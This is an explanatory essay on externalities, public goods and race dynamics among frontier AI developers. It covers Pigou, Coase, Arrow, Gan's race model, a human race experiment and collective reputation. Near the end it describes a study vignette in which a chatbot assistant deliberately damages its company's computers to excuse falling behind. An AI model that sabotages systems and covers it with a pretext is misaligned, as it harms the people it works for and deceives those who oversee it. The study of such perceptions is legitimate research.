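# Externalities and missing markets in frontier AI development

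## Externalities, public goods and missing markets, with a worked example

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who chose the activity causing it, and that no price reflects. For example, a factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the neighbours' washing that the factory's smoke dirties. Economists have studied externalities for about a century, mostly using examples such as farms, factories and lighthouses. The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models also produce them. One company's accident can bring regulation on its rivals, and its safety research can save them the expense of doing their own. When no contract covers such an effect, it does not appear in the accounts of the company that causes it.

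A frontier developer, or developer for short, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. No authority keeps a list of them. The closest substitute is a table in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which sets out the published safety frameworks of twelve companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, xAI, Magic, Naver and G42. A company can publish a framework without having a frontier model, so the table may include companies that are not frontier developers. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clearly at the frontier, and Meta and xAI train models not far behind. The table includes no Chinese company, although by the report's figures 24.2% of the "notable" models of 2024 came from China, compared with 64.5% from the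 United States.

### Private and social returns

Pigou gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He compared what one more unit of investment returns to the investor, its private net product, with what it returns to everybody, its social net product. Self-interested investors move their money until private returns are roughly equal everywhere. Where private and social returns differ, investors therefore put too much into some activities and too little into others.

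Pigou argued that the gap opens when A sells a service to B and in doing so also helps or harms other people, but A cannot charge those he helps and those he harms cannot make him pay. For example, a lamp at a private door also lights the street, and rabbits from one landowner's game preserve run onto the neighbour's fields. Pigou ranked scientific research as the most important of the uncharged benefits, because an inventor often can neither patent an improvement nor keep it secret, and the reward soon passes to the public through lower prices. He proposed that the state subsidise activities that help others and tax those that harm them. Economists now use the term Pigouvian tax for a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. To internalise an externality is to make the decision-maker bear the cost or receive the benefit that used to fall on others, whether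 by a tax or in some other way.

Pigou's definition covers only effects on people who are "not producers of like services", and he discussed effects among producers of the same commodity in a separate chapter. The effects among producers are the ones of interest for frontier AI, but they are complicated because rivals routinely harm one another just by competing, and much of that harm is no loss to society.

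Canal owners opposed the early railways, arguing that railways would ruin the value of canals. Pigou called such arguments "wholly fallacious". Suppose a company sells 100 units at a price of 5, and a rival's better method forces the price down to 4. The company loses 100 and its customers gain 100. Pigou showed that buyers also gain whatever the old owners lose if the rival takes over all the sales, because the new method displaces the old only by selling at a price at which the old plant would have earned nothing above its running costs. This is a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through market prices. Similarly, when one AI developer's purchases raise the price of chips for other developers, chip sellers receive the extra money those developers pay.

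Pigou also considered the objection that if new inventions can wipe out the value of expensive plant at short notice, investors may build less of it. He granted this, but answered that holding back a better method also delays the next invention, since people improve the methods they can watch in operation. He thought that this "almost certainly turns the balance" in favour of ordinary competition. His answer holds for methods that harm others only by taking their customers. If a method also endangers bystanders, that danger has to be counted separately.

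Business stealing is a gain that a company makes only by taking customers or a prize from a rival, so the companies as a group gain nothing. For example, if three developers compete for one contract worth 30 to the winner and each spends 8, together they keep 6. If each spends 1, one of them still wins and together they keep 27. The extra spending is a waste for the developers as a group, but whether it is a waste for society depends on what it buys, since the customer may get a better model.

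A single release can have all of these effects. It may lower the price of rival models (pecuniary), draw away their customers (business stealing), and give a criminal a tool for attacking a hospital. The damage to the hospital is a real externality, with no offsetting gain to buyers elsewhere.

### Public goods and free-riding

Some benefits reach everybody once anyone has paid for them. Paul Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954) gave the theory of such goods its modern form and called them collective consumption goods. Minasian (1963), in *The Case of a Pure Public Good*, quotes their defining property, that one person's use "leads to no subtraction" from anyone else's. The usual definition of a public good today adds that nobody can easily keep others from using it. Minasian's example was television broadcasting. A second company can likewise apply a published method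 for finding flaws in an AI model without leaving less of it for the first.

Samuelson concluded that no decentralised price system could determine how much of such a good to supply. The difficulty is finding out what people would pay. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes his article on the "false signals" that each person gains by giving, that is, by pretending to value the good less than he does. For example, suppose a testing method costs 12 to develop and is worth 10 to each of three companies, which agree to split the bill in proportion to the value each declares. If one company declares nothing and the other two are honest, it pays nothing and still uses the method, while they pay 6 each. Using a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding. If all three companies do this, nobody develops the method, and together they forgo a net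 gain of 18.

### Bargains and missing markets

Forty years after Pigou's book, Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, criticized the habit of asking only how to restrain whoever causes harm. He argued that harm is reciprocal, since protecting a doctor from the noise of a confectioner's machinery harms the confectioner, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's crops. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year, three steers destroy 6 tons, and a ton sells for $1. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, the third steer adds $3 to his costs. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the third steer, and he loses that money if he keeps it. Either way the third steer costs him $3, so he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more than that $3 plus his other costs of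 raising it. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule, and the law only determines who pays whom.

This result depends on bargaining being costless, an assumption that Coase himself called very unrealistic. People who want to trade must find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When these steps cost more than the bargain would gain, the harm continues and the initial legal position does matter. Coase suspected that economists overrated government regulation as the alternative, but he accepted that it could do better where a nuisance affects many people. He thought only detailed study of actual cases could settle where to use it.

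Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, put externalities and bargaining into one framework by treating each effect of one person's action on another as a separate commodity. With three developers and one activity, such as testing, there are nine commodities, because each developer's testing affects all three developers, including itself. Six of these commodities are effects of one company on another. If all nine had prices, the standard proof that competitive markets leave no mutual gain unused would apply without change. In practice, the six cross-effects usually have no price. Externalities are, in Arrow's words, "a special case" of "the failure of markets to exist". A market is missing in this sense when there is no trade in something that people would pay to have or to avoid. Insurance against a rival's accident would be an example.

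Arrow gave several reasons why such markets fail to appear. A seller must be able to exclude people who do not pay, but nobody can supply clean air to one resident of a street and withhold it from the next. The market for each cross-effect would also have only one buyer and one seller, so no competition would push them towards a price, and each may hold out for most of the gain.

Lack of information is another obstacle. Two parties cannot make a contract that depends on an event if one of them won't be able to tell whether it happened. An insurer can see that a building burned down without knowing whether the owner was careless, and a fully insured owner has less reason to take care because the insurer will bear the loss. This problem is called moral hazard. Arrow also cautioned that some markets are absent because the most anyone would pay is less than the least anyone would accept, and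 that their absence is not evidence of waste.

### Three developers and a precaution

Suppose that each of three developers can take a precaution, say a longer security check before release. It costs the company that takes it 12, and it lowers expected losses by 10 for each of the three, because an accident at one would hurt them all. Expected losses are the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. One developer's result then depends on what the other two do:

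| How many of the others take the precaution | Its result if it takes the precaution | Its result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 |
| One | 20 − 12 = 8 | 10 |
| Both | 30 − 12 = 18 | 20 |

In every row, the developer does better by 2 if it skips the precaution. All three therefore skip it, and each ends with 0 instead of the 18 it would have had if all three had taken it. Each precaution would have produced 30 of benefit for a cost of 12, but 20 of that benefit goes to the other two companies, and the developer bearing the cost does not count it. In general, with n developers, a cost c and a benefit b to each, a developer acts alone only if b is greater than c, while the group benefits whenever n × b is greater than c. Developers therefore skip precautions that would benefit the group when the cost lies between b and n × b, here between 10 and 30.

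All three developers would sign a contract to take the precaution if it bound nobody unless all signed, because each would then compare 18 with 0. Without that condition, a developer might refuse to sign and hope that the other two go ahead anyway. They could, since a contract between two still leaves each of them 8 better off, and the third would gain 20 without taking the precaution. A Pigouvian tax of 20 on skipping the precaution would have the same effect as the full contract. The transaction costs that Coase listed make such a contract hard for real developers to reach. The same arithmetic applies if the precaution is a slower release, though a prize for coming first then adds to the temptation to skip it.

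The example assumes that everyone knows the numbers, and that the second and third precautions each save as much as the first. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If later precautions save less, the gain from a full contract shrinks.

### The developers' interest and society's

The calculations so far have counted only the developers' costs and benefits. Suppose a more thorough precaution costs 40, and saves the three developers 30 in total and the public 60. The developers would reject it even if they could bargain with one another for free, because as a group they would lose 10. But the precaution is worthwhile for society as a whole, because its total benefit is 90 and its cost is 40.

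The opposite can also happen. Suppose a delay costs the developers 12 and saves them 30, but costs the public 25 because useful products arrive late. The developers would agree to it, and society would be worse off by 7.

| Measure | Cost to developers | Saving to developers | Effect on the public | Net result for developers | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared precaution | 12 | 30 | 0 | +18 | +18 |
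| Thorough precaution | 40 | 30 | +60 | −10 | +50 |
| Agreed delay | 12 | 30 | −25 | +18 | −7 |

With free bargaining, the public could pay the developers between 10 and 60 to take the thorough precaution, and everybody would gain. But millions of people cannot easily negotiate with three companies. Arrow also saw a bias in bargaining, which is easier among producers than between producers and consumers, and this is why cartels can survive. He cited Adam Smith's remark that people of the same trade seldom meet without scheming to raise prices. Unanimous support for an agreement among developers is therefore weak evidence that the public should support it too.

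In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this reasoning to AI companies early on. They noted that competition rewards safe products when buyers can judge safety, which buyers of complex AI systems mostly cannot do. Failures also hurt people who did not buy the product. They gave the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall, in which a possible brake fault in more than 8,000 vehicles endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the occupants.

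They then treated responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each company would take more care if it could count on the others to do the same. They explicitly assumed that companies would themselves prefer risk levels closer to the social optimum. All three worked at OpenAI, and they believed that many companies have this preference. If they were right, an agreement among developers could close much of the gap to the social optimum. But if companies count only their own losses, they would agree to take the shared precaution but not the thorough one.

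### How the International AI Safety Report describes the problem

Bengio and colleagues list market failures as one of four kinds of difficulty in managing the risks of general-purpose AI, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers hold and outsiders lack, and weak institutions. Arrow would have counted the information gap between developers and outsiders as a market failure too, since poor information is one of his reasons why markets do not form. Bengio and colleagues' central claim is that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. Their example is intimate images made with an AI system without the consent of the person shown. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product.

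A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset may face the same choice. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on the long-term effect is limited. It is also uncertain whether liability law can fill the gap, partly because responsibility is spread across those who develop a model, build applications on it, and deploy or use those applications.

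The passage is cautiously worded, often using "may" and "can", and it does not estimate the size of any of these failures. Its examples of harm concern the public, so it is mainly relevant to the gap between developers' interests and society's. It discusses only one effect that developers have on one another, the pressure to move fast.

There are at least five such effects. A developer's speed adds to a risk of catastrophe that all developers share. Its accidents can reduce trust in its rivals among customers and regulators who cannot tell one developer from another. Other developers can learn from tests that one company pays for where to look for trouble in their own models. Safety knowledge, such as research papers and incident reports, comes close to Samuelson's public good. Released models have the most mixed effects. Rivals can train on a model's outputs to copy some of its abilities,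 a practice known as distillation. If a company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can build on them, to improve the model or to misuse it.

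## Why each developer moves faster than the group would choose

When one developer slows down to do more safety research, all developers face a smaller risk of catastrophe, but only the one that slows down loses time. As with the shared precaution, most of the benefit goes to the others. A developer that arrives early may also win customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, an advantage that skipping the precaution did not offer.

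*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines the two motives in one model and calculates how much each contributes. Under the paper's inputs, three competing developers get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. One binding limit on all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. The inputs are assumptions about a scenario, and some results depend heavily on them.

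### The choice each developer makes

The takeoff period, as Gan calls it, begins when an AI system can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers divides its own computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%. Each developer picks a share x for capability research, keeps it fixed for the whole period, and uses the rest to serve customers.

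A higher x shortens the period, but less than proportionally. Doubling x from 25% to 50% shortens it from 22.1 months to 18. Computing power doubles every six months whatever a developer decides, so a slower developer has more computing power at each later stage. Quadrupling the computing power used for research also only doubles the pace.

In this model, if any one developer loses control of an AI system or has another catastrophic failure, all developers lose everything they stood to gain. A capable model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one adds danger with each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise have been. Going slowly therefore means more months of exposure, but also more safety knowledge at each stage. With Gan's inputs, the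 extra knowledge reduces the danger more than the longer exposure increases it.

The hazard is the danger per month, and its sum over the whole period is the cumulative hazard H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The central quantity in the model is V, the amount by which H falls if every developer takes one month longer. When all of them put 50% of their computing power into research, V is 8.3% a month, so another month of delay would lower H by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. V is smaller at lower research shares. Developers therefore slow down until V is so small that another month of delay is no longer worth what they give up for it.

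### Three stopping points

The cost of delaying another month depends on who decides. Under a common rule, all developers arrive together, so a delay doesn't change anyone's chance of winning the prize, and its only cost is that profits come later. Gan uses a monthly discount rate r of 0.25%, so money received a month later is worth 0.25% less. The best common rule for the developers as a group therefore slows them until V = r.

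Now suppose each developer decides for itself, and the prize goes to one of them at random, regardless of speed. Each developer's models cause one Nth of the danger, so if one developer alone takes a month longer, H falls by V/N. Each of the N developers gains V/N, but the one deciding weighs only its own gain against the cost r. It stops slowing down when V/N = r, or V = Nr. With three developers, that is 0.75% a month. The additional 0.50 percentage points come from the hazard externality, the catastrophe risk that a developer's speed imposes on others.

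Arriving early also improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. Suppose that every developer that survives the period has a business worth 1, and that one of the three wins a further prize of 3. With no head start, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize and so expects 2 in total. The parameter κ measures how strongly the market rewards a head start. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-month lead raises a developer's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%. That adds 0.05 to the 2 it expects, a gain of 2.5%. A one-year lead would multiply its odds against either rival by about 2.5.

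A developer that takes a month longer now gives up this 2.5% as well as the 0.25% from discounting. It stops when V/3 equals 2.75%, so when V is 8.25%, which the paper rounds to 8.3%. For any number of developers, a one-month lead is worth κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake, here one half. Adding r and multiplying by N gives the condition for the race:

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

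The race figure of about 8.3% consists of 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest over the prize. The contest part is business stealing, since the prize is the same size whoever wins it.

| Who decides | Stops when V is | Research share | Length of period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% a month | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
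| Each developer, no prize for speed | 0.75% a month | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer, racing for the prize | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

In this scenario, the developers themselves lose heavily by racing. In the model, their expected joint profits are about 3.3 times as high under the common rule, because their chance of keeping their businesses is 94% instead of 25%, and waiting another 51 months costs them only about 12% of the value. But a research share of 0.06% is nearly a complete pause, and it is hard to imagine companies agreeing to one. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7%, the period lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

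The common rule is also best only for the developers. Gan leaves out what customers gain from better models and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. In a catastrophe, the public would lose far more than the developers' profits, which is a reason to go slower still, but the public would also wait four more years for whatever good the technology does.

### Why the prize and the shared danger are hard to separate

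The probability of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. The share of this gap that comes from the prize depends on what is removed first. If arriving early no longer improves a developer's odds, the probability of catastrophe falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap.

Suppose instead that each developer first has to count all the danger its research creates, including the danger to the others, while the prize remains. It then stops when V is 2.75% and puts 3.1% of its computing power into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 33%. Removing the prize then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize closes 65% of the gap.

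The two answers differ because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts one third of the danger it creates acts as though every private gain from speed were three times as large, and most of that gain comes from the prize. In this scenario, a policy that removed only one of the forces would therefore close much of the gap between the two answers.

### One developer's restraint

If one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share and the other two remain free, they slow down from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan calculates that this reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

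Most of that improvement comes from the restrained developer's own models, which were causing a third of the danger. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the formula would give a probability of about 61%, so their reaction accounts for only four percentage points. Milder restraint does little better by this measure, since a developer that cuts its share to 10% achieves 30% of the improvement that a common rule at 10% would.

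When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on the ratio of the prize to the value of an ordinary surviving business. With N developers, the rivals also slow down if this ratio is above N(N−2) and speed up if it is below. The threshold is 3 for three developers. The inputs put the ratio at exactly 3, so the rivals would not change their speed in response to a small slowdown.

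A promise by all three developers to keep to the common share would not hold by itself either. At that share, another month of delay is worth 0.25%, but a developer acting alone would slow down only if the month were worth at least 8.3%, so each would gain by speeding up again.

### Publishing everything at once

In Gan's model, developers move at the pace of the common rule, without any limits on their research, if they all publish their capability findings immediately and in full. They then work from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead and the prize no longer gives them a reason to move faster.

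Making findings public also removes the hazard externality. A developer that keeps its findings private gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival when it works harder, but counts only a fraction of the danger. If findings are public, its extra work moves the common frontier 1/N as far as the same extra work by all N developers would. Its own arrival date and the shared danger both change by that same 1/N, so it weighs them as the group would and stops at V = r. This condition fixes the developers' average research share but not how they divide the work.

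Publication might accelerate AI in practice, as most people would expect. The model's contrary result requires every developer to publish all its research immediately. If findings come out after a delay, the developer that made them has a head start until then, which restores part of the contest. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. Real releases of model weights are much further from full, immediate publication.

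### How much depends on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also took from it a lower probability, 40%, for the case where outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. All four numbers are judgments, and Gan added further assumptions, including the discount rate, the size of the prize and a research share of 50% in the race.

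The value of κ comes from that last assumption. At a research share of 50%, V is 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of that, so Gan set κ so that the contest accounts for the other 7.5. Nobody has measured how strongly the market for AI rewards a head start. If real developers race for another reason, such as thinking the danger is much smaller than 75%, the calculation would still attribute their speed to the prize.

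The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, and κ is refitted, V in the race is only 1.7%. The common rule lowers the probability to 3.8%, so the gap between the race and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. Removing the prize closes 69% of this smaller gap if done first and 20% if done second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does.

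Below about 11.8%, developers would put more than 50% of their computing power into research even without a prize for speed, and no positive κ fits. The surveys Gan cites of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so they should be lower than the model's figure, but they are close enough to make the size of the contest part very uncertain.

The fit also fails if the period is shorter than about 13 months, because the same danger is then packed into less time and hurrying through it avoids more exposure. It fails too if the probability under the outside-assessor regime is above about 49%, which would mean that safety research achieves less, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from models in use rather than from training new ones.

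A failed fit means only that no value of κ makes 50% the share that developers would choose. With κ kept at 0.075, developers facing a period of 9 or 12 months race harder and put 95% into research. Other inputs would remove the case for delay. If safety research produced no knowledge, extra months would only add exposure, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. A small enough danger has a similar effect. At a full-speed probability of 5%, V at a research share of 50% is 0.31% a month, barely above the 0.25% at which the common rule stops. If the full-speed probability were below about 4%, V would be below 0.25%.

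### Whether a greater danger slows the race

Models of AI races go back to *Racing to the precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, as described in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), several teams compete to be the first to build an AI, and taking more care lowers a team's chance of being first. Only one team succeeds, and whether there is a catastrophe depends on how careful that team was. *Racing to the precipice* mainly examines how the teams' choices change with what they know about their own and each other's strength. Later models keep the trade-off between speed and safety but differ on most other points, including whether a larger catastrophe would make developers more careful.

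*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the risk of a shared disaster need not deter developers from racing to deploy. Two players can each deploy a powerful AI system, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. Suppose that deployment costs 10, the prize is 30, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player loses 100 in a disaster. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6, while letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. Each player therefore prefers to deploy, even though it expects a loss. If each player loses 1,000 in a disaster instead, the two values are −186 and −200. Deploying is still better by 14, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same whichever player deploys.

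A larger disaster widens the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the suicide region. In this example, the region runs from a prize of 12.5 to 37.5 when the disaster costs 100, and extends to 262.5 when it costs 1,000. The effect is stronger if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because a worse disaster then gives it another reason to deploy first.

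The cancellation relies on Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with a system just as likely to fail, so waiting prevents nothing. In Gan's model, each developer's own systems add to the danger, so holding back reduces it, and a higher hazard makes delay more valuable. Tan's assumption fits the last weeks before two similar launches better than it fits years of research, when a delay could still make both systems safer. Tan makes a comparable point about an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race has started and mutual restraint is stable if the risk is large enough.

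Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Tan's in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by letting two firms watch each other and adjust their speed at any time. In their model, a safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutions, and it rises at a constant rate slower than the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

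Racing together makes both firms' profits grow faster than keeping pace with the threshold, so restraint is better for both only when the hazard exceeds the extra growth. If profits would grow by 4% a year in a race and by 2% at the threshold's pace, the hazard must be above 2% a year. That doesn't mean the firms will restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh look for strategies in which neither firm could gain by changing its own behaviour. When the hazard is low, only racing meets this condition. In a middle range, both racing and restraint do, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the hazard is high, only restraint does. In that case, a firm that gets ahead pauses until the threshold or its rival has caught up.

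This qualifies Gan's finding that a voluntary promise would not hold. In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and keep it, so none can respond when a rival breaks its word. If two firms can see each other's progress, the threat of racing later can be enough to keep both slow now. The threat works less well if firms can hide their capabilities, because one can then build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer the lag before capabilities become visible, the harder restraint is to sustain. Their model has only two firms, and watching several rivals would presumably be harder.

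### Whether more developers make it worse

In Gan's main case, racing developers stop at a V of 5.0% when there are two of them, 8.3% when there are three and 10.6% when there are four. The research share rises from 11% to 50% and then to the maximum of 95%, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Each additional developer gives the others another rival to take the prize from and reduces the fraction of the total danger that any one developer causes.

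Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree that a more divided industry is more dangerous, but for a different reason. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed total among more firms shifts it towards speed. Gan instead gives each new developer its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They conclude that consolidation could improve welfare in some circumstances.

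Polborn's own earlier model supports the opposite conclusion. Each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology, and looser restraints make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize. A catastrophe happens if the least restrained technology passes some level that nobody knows in advance. A player with no rivals would be fairly careful. With N players, where N is at least two, the benefit of loosening restraints a little is proportional to (N−1)/N². This falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest when more players take part. Two players are therefore the worst case, at least when winning is worth little compared with avoiding the catastrophe.

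The same expression appears in Gan's model, where a one-month lead raises a developer's chance of winning by κ(N−1)/N². The two models differ in how the danger changes when a developer joins. In Gan's main case, the total danger at a given research share stays the same and is split among more developers, so each causes less of it and has less reason to hold back. In Polborn's model, only the most reckless player's choice matters, so a player that is more reckless than the others causes all of the additional risk, however many others there are.

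Gan also tried a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The contest part of the race condition then peaks at three developers and falls afterwards, and research shares can fall too. The probability of catastrophe still rose with every developer added, up to five, the most Gan tried, because any of them could start one. Which version is more accurate depends on the kind of failure. The most reckless developer determines the risk if a certain level of capability is dangerous for reasons that apply to everyone's systems, but every additional developer adds to the risk if each can make its own mistakes.

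### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs with each person representing a company, and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

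Players also earned small amounts in each round. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

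| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two.

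Their main findings come from unplanned analyses. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the other player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, which multiplied the odds by about 2.4 in one regression. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After rounds in which both had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only in the analysis that included each player's first choice (p = 0.048), not in the one without it (p = 0.113). After rounds in which both had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way.

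Participants in the experiment matched a rival's risk-taking, as one would expect if promises of restraint collapse once somebody breaks one. The experiment doesn't show that competition caused the risk-taking. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison with people developing alone, and two players who both chose Unsafe earned more per round than two who both chose Safe. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, a limit that Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, so their race has a contest for a prize but no hazard externality.

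The experiment had only two players per race, so it cannot settle the disagreement about how the number of competitors affects the race. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models instead of people and with two to five players. The effect of adding competitors differed from one model to the next. Some models could state the rules correctly but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs, so it is unclear how much, if at all, their choices were responses to the competition.

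## How one developer's accident costs the others

In the race experiment with people, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A real accident at one AI company can also hurt its rivals, in four ways, even if it is far less severe than the catastrophe in Gan's model.

After one developer has an accident, customers who cannot tell developers apart may lose trust in all of them. Governments may respond with rules or investigations that cover the whole industry. If several developers depend on the same supplier, such as a cloud provider or a testing contractor, its failure can disrupt them all. And one company's AI system can directly damage another company's computers or data.

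Rivals can also gain from an accident. Some customers who leave the developer at fault will move to its competitors, and engineers at other companies can check their own models for whatever went wrong. Learning from the mistake benefits developers as a group, but customers who switch only move revenue from one developer to another, which economists call business stealing.

Suppose three developers each have customers worth 100, and the first has an accident. It loses 30, of which 20 goes to its two rivals and 10 leaves the market. Each rival gains 10 but loses 5 because some of its own customers stop using AI. The rivals end with 105 each and the first developer with 70, so the group has lost 20 although two of them are better off. A rival's sales or share price can therefore rise after an accident even if trust in the industry falls.

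Society's losses from an accident can differ from the losses of developers as a group. If customers had trusted AI models too much, some of them were right to leave. A new rule costs developers money but may prevent harm that outweighs the expense. Damage to another company's systems is more clearly a loss to society, because the victim's repair costs bring no matching gain to anyone's customers.

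### Judging a company by its industry's record

A group's collective reputation is the trust that outsiders place in the group as a whole. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, offered what he believed was the first formal model of it. Collective reputation matters only when outsiders know some, but not all, of what each member has done. Outsiders who knew everything about a member would have no use for the group's record. But they must know something, because otherwise members couldn't earn trust by behaving well and would have no reason to protect the group's name.

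In the model, people deal with one new partner after another, and each partner decides how far to trust them. Some people never cheat, some always do, and the rest, whom Tirole calls opportunists, weigh the immediate gain from cheating against the trust they may lose later. Partners only sometimes find out that a person has cheated before.

A hospital deciding how much access to give a developer's AI model faces a similar choice. Suppose wide access is worth 10 to the hospital if the developer is careful and 1 if it is careless, while limited access is worth 6 if the developer is careful and 4 if it is careless. Wide access is then the better choice if the probability that the developer is careful is above 3/7, or about 43%. Suppose also that the hospital discovers a careless developer's past half of the time.

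Suppose 20% of developers are careless. Out of every 100, the 80 careful ones and 10 of the 20 careless ones have records that look clean. A developer with a clean-looking record is therefore careful with a probability of 80/90, or 89%, and gets wide access. If 80% are careless, the 20 careful developers and 40 of the 80 careless ones look clean. The probability falls to 20/60, or 33%, so the hospital gives limited access even to a developer that has never made a mistake.

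Both trust in an industry and suspicion of it can persist, because each affects how developers behave. When outsiders trust the industry, a clean record brings better business, so opportunists have a reason to keep one. Under general suspicion, a clean record earns little, so they stop investing in it, and the suspicion turns out to be justified.

Tirole then supposes that cheating becomes more profitable for a single period and people cheat. Under his assumptions, the group never recovers. Those who cheated now have less reason to be honest because their record is already damaged. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but partners cannot tell them from older members and distrust them too. If the distrust lasts long enough, the newcomers also cheat, and partners then distrust the next generation. A one-period crackdown on cheating, by contrast, has no lasting effect. Tirole presents this asymmetry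 as an example, without a general proof.

Frontier developers fit the model only in part, because they are few and well known, and large customers can investigate each one. The model also concerns deliberate cheating, whereas accidents can happen to careful companies. The model fits better when outsiders know little about a developer, such as one that enters the market after a scandal and has no record of its own. With so few companies, one accident also changes the industry's average a good deal.

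### Whether people blame all AIs for one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) used two online experiments with participants in the United States to test whether people generalise in this way. In the first, about 720 participants each read about an assistant at work, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately damaged the company's computers to have an excuse for falling behind, and coworkers suffered as a result. In the other, the assistant followed normal procedure and nothing unusual happened.

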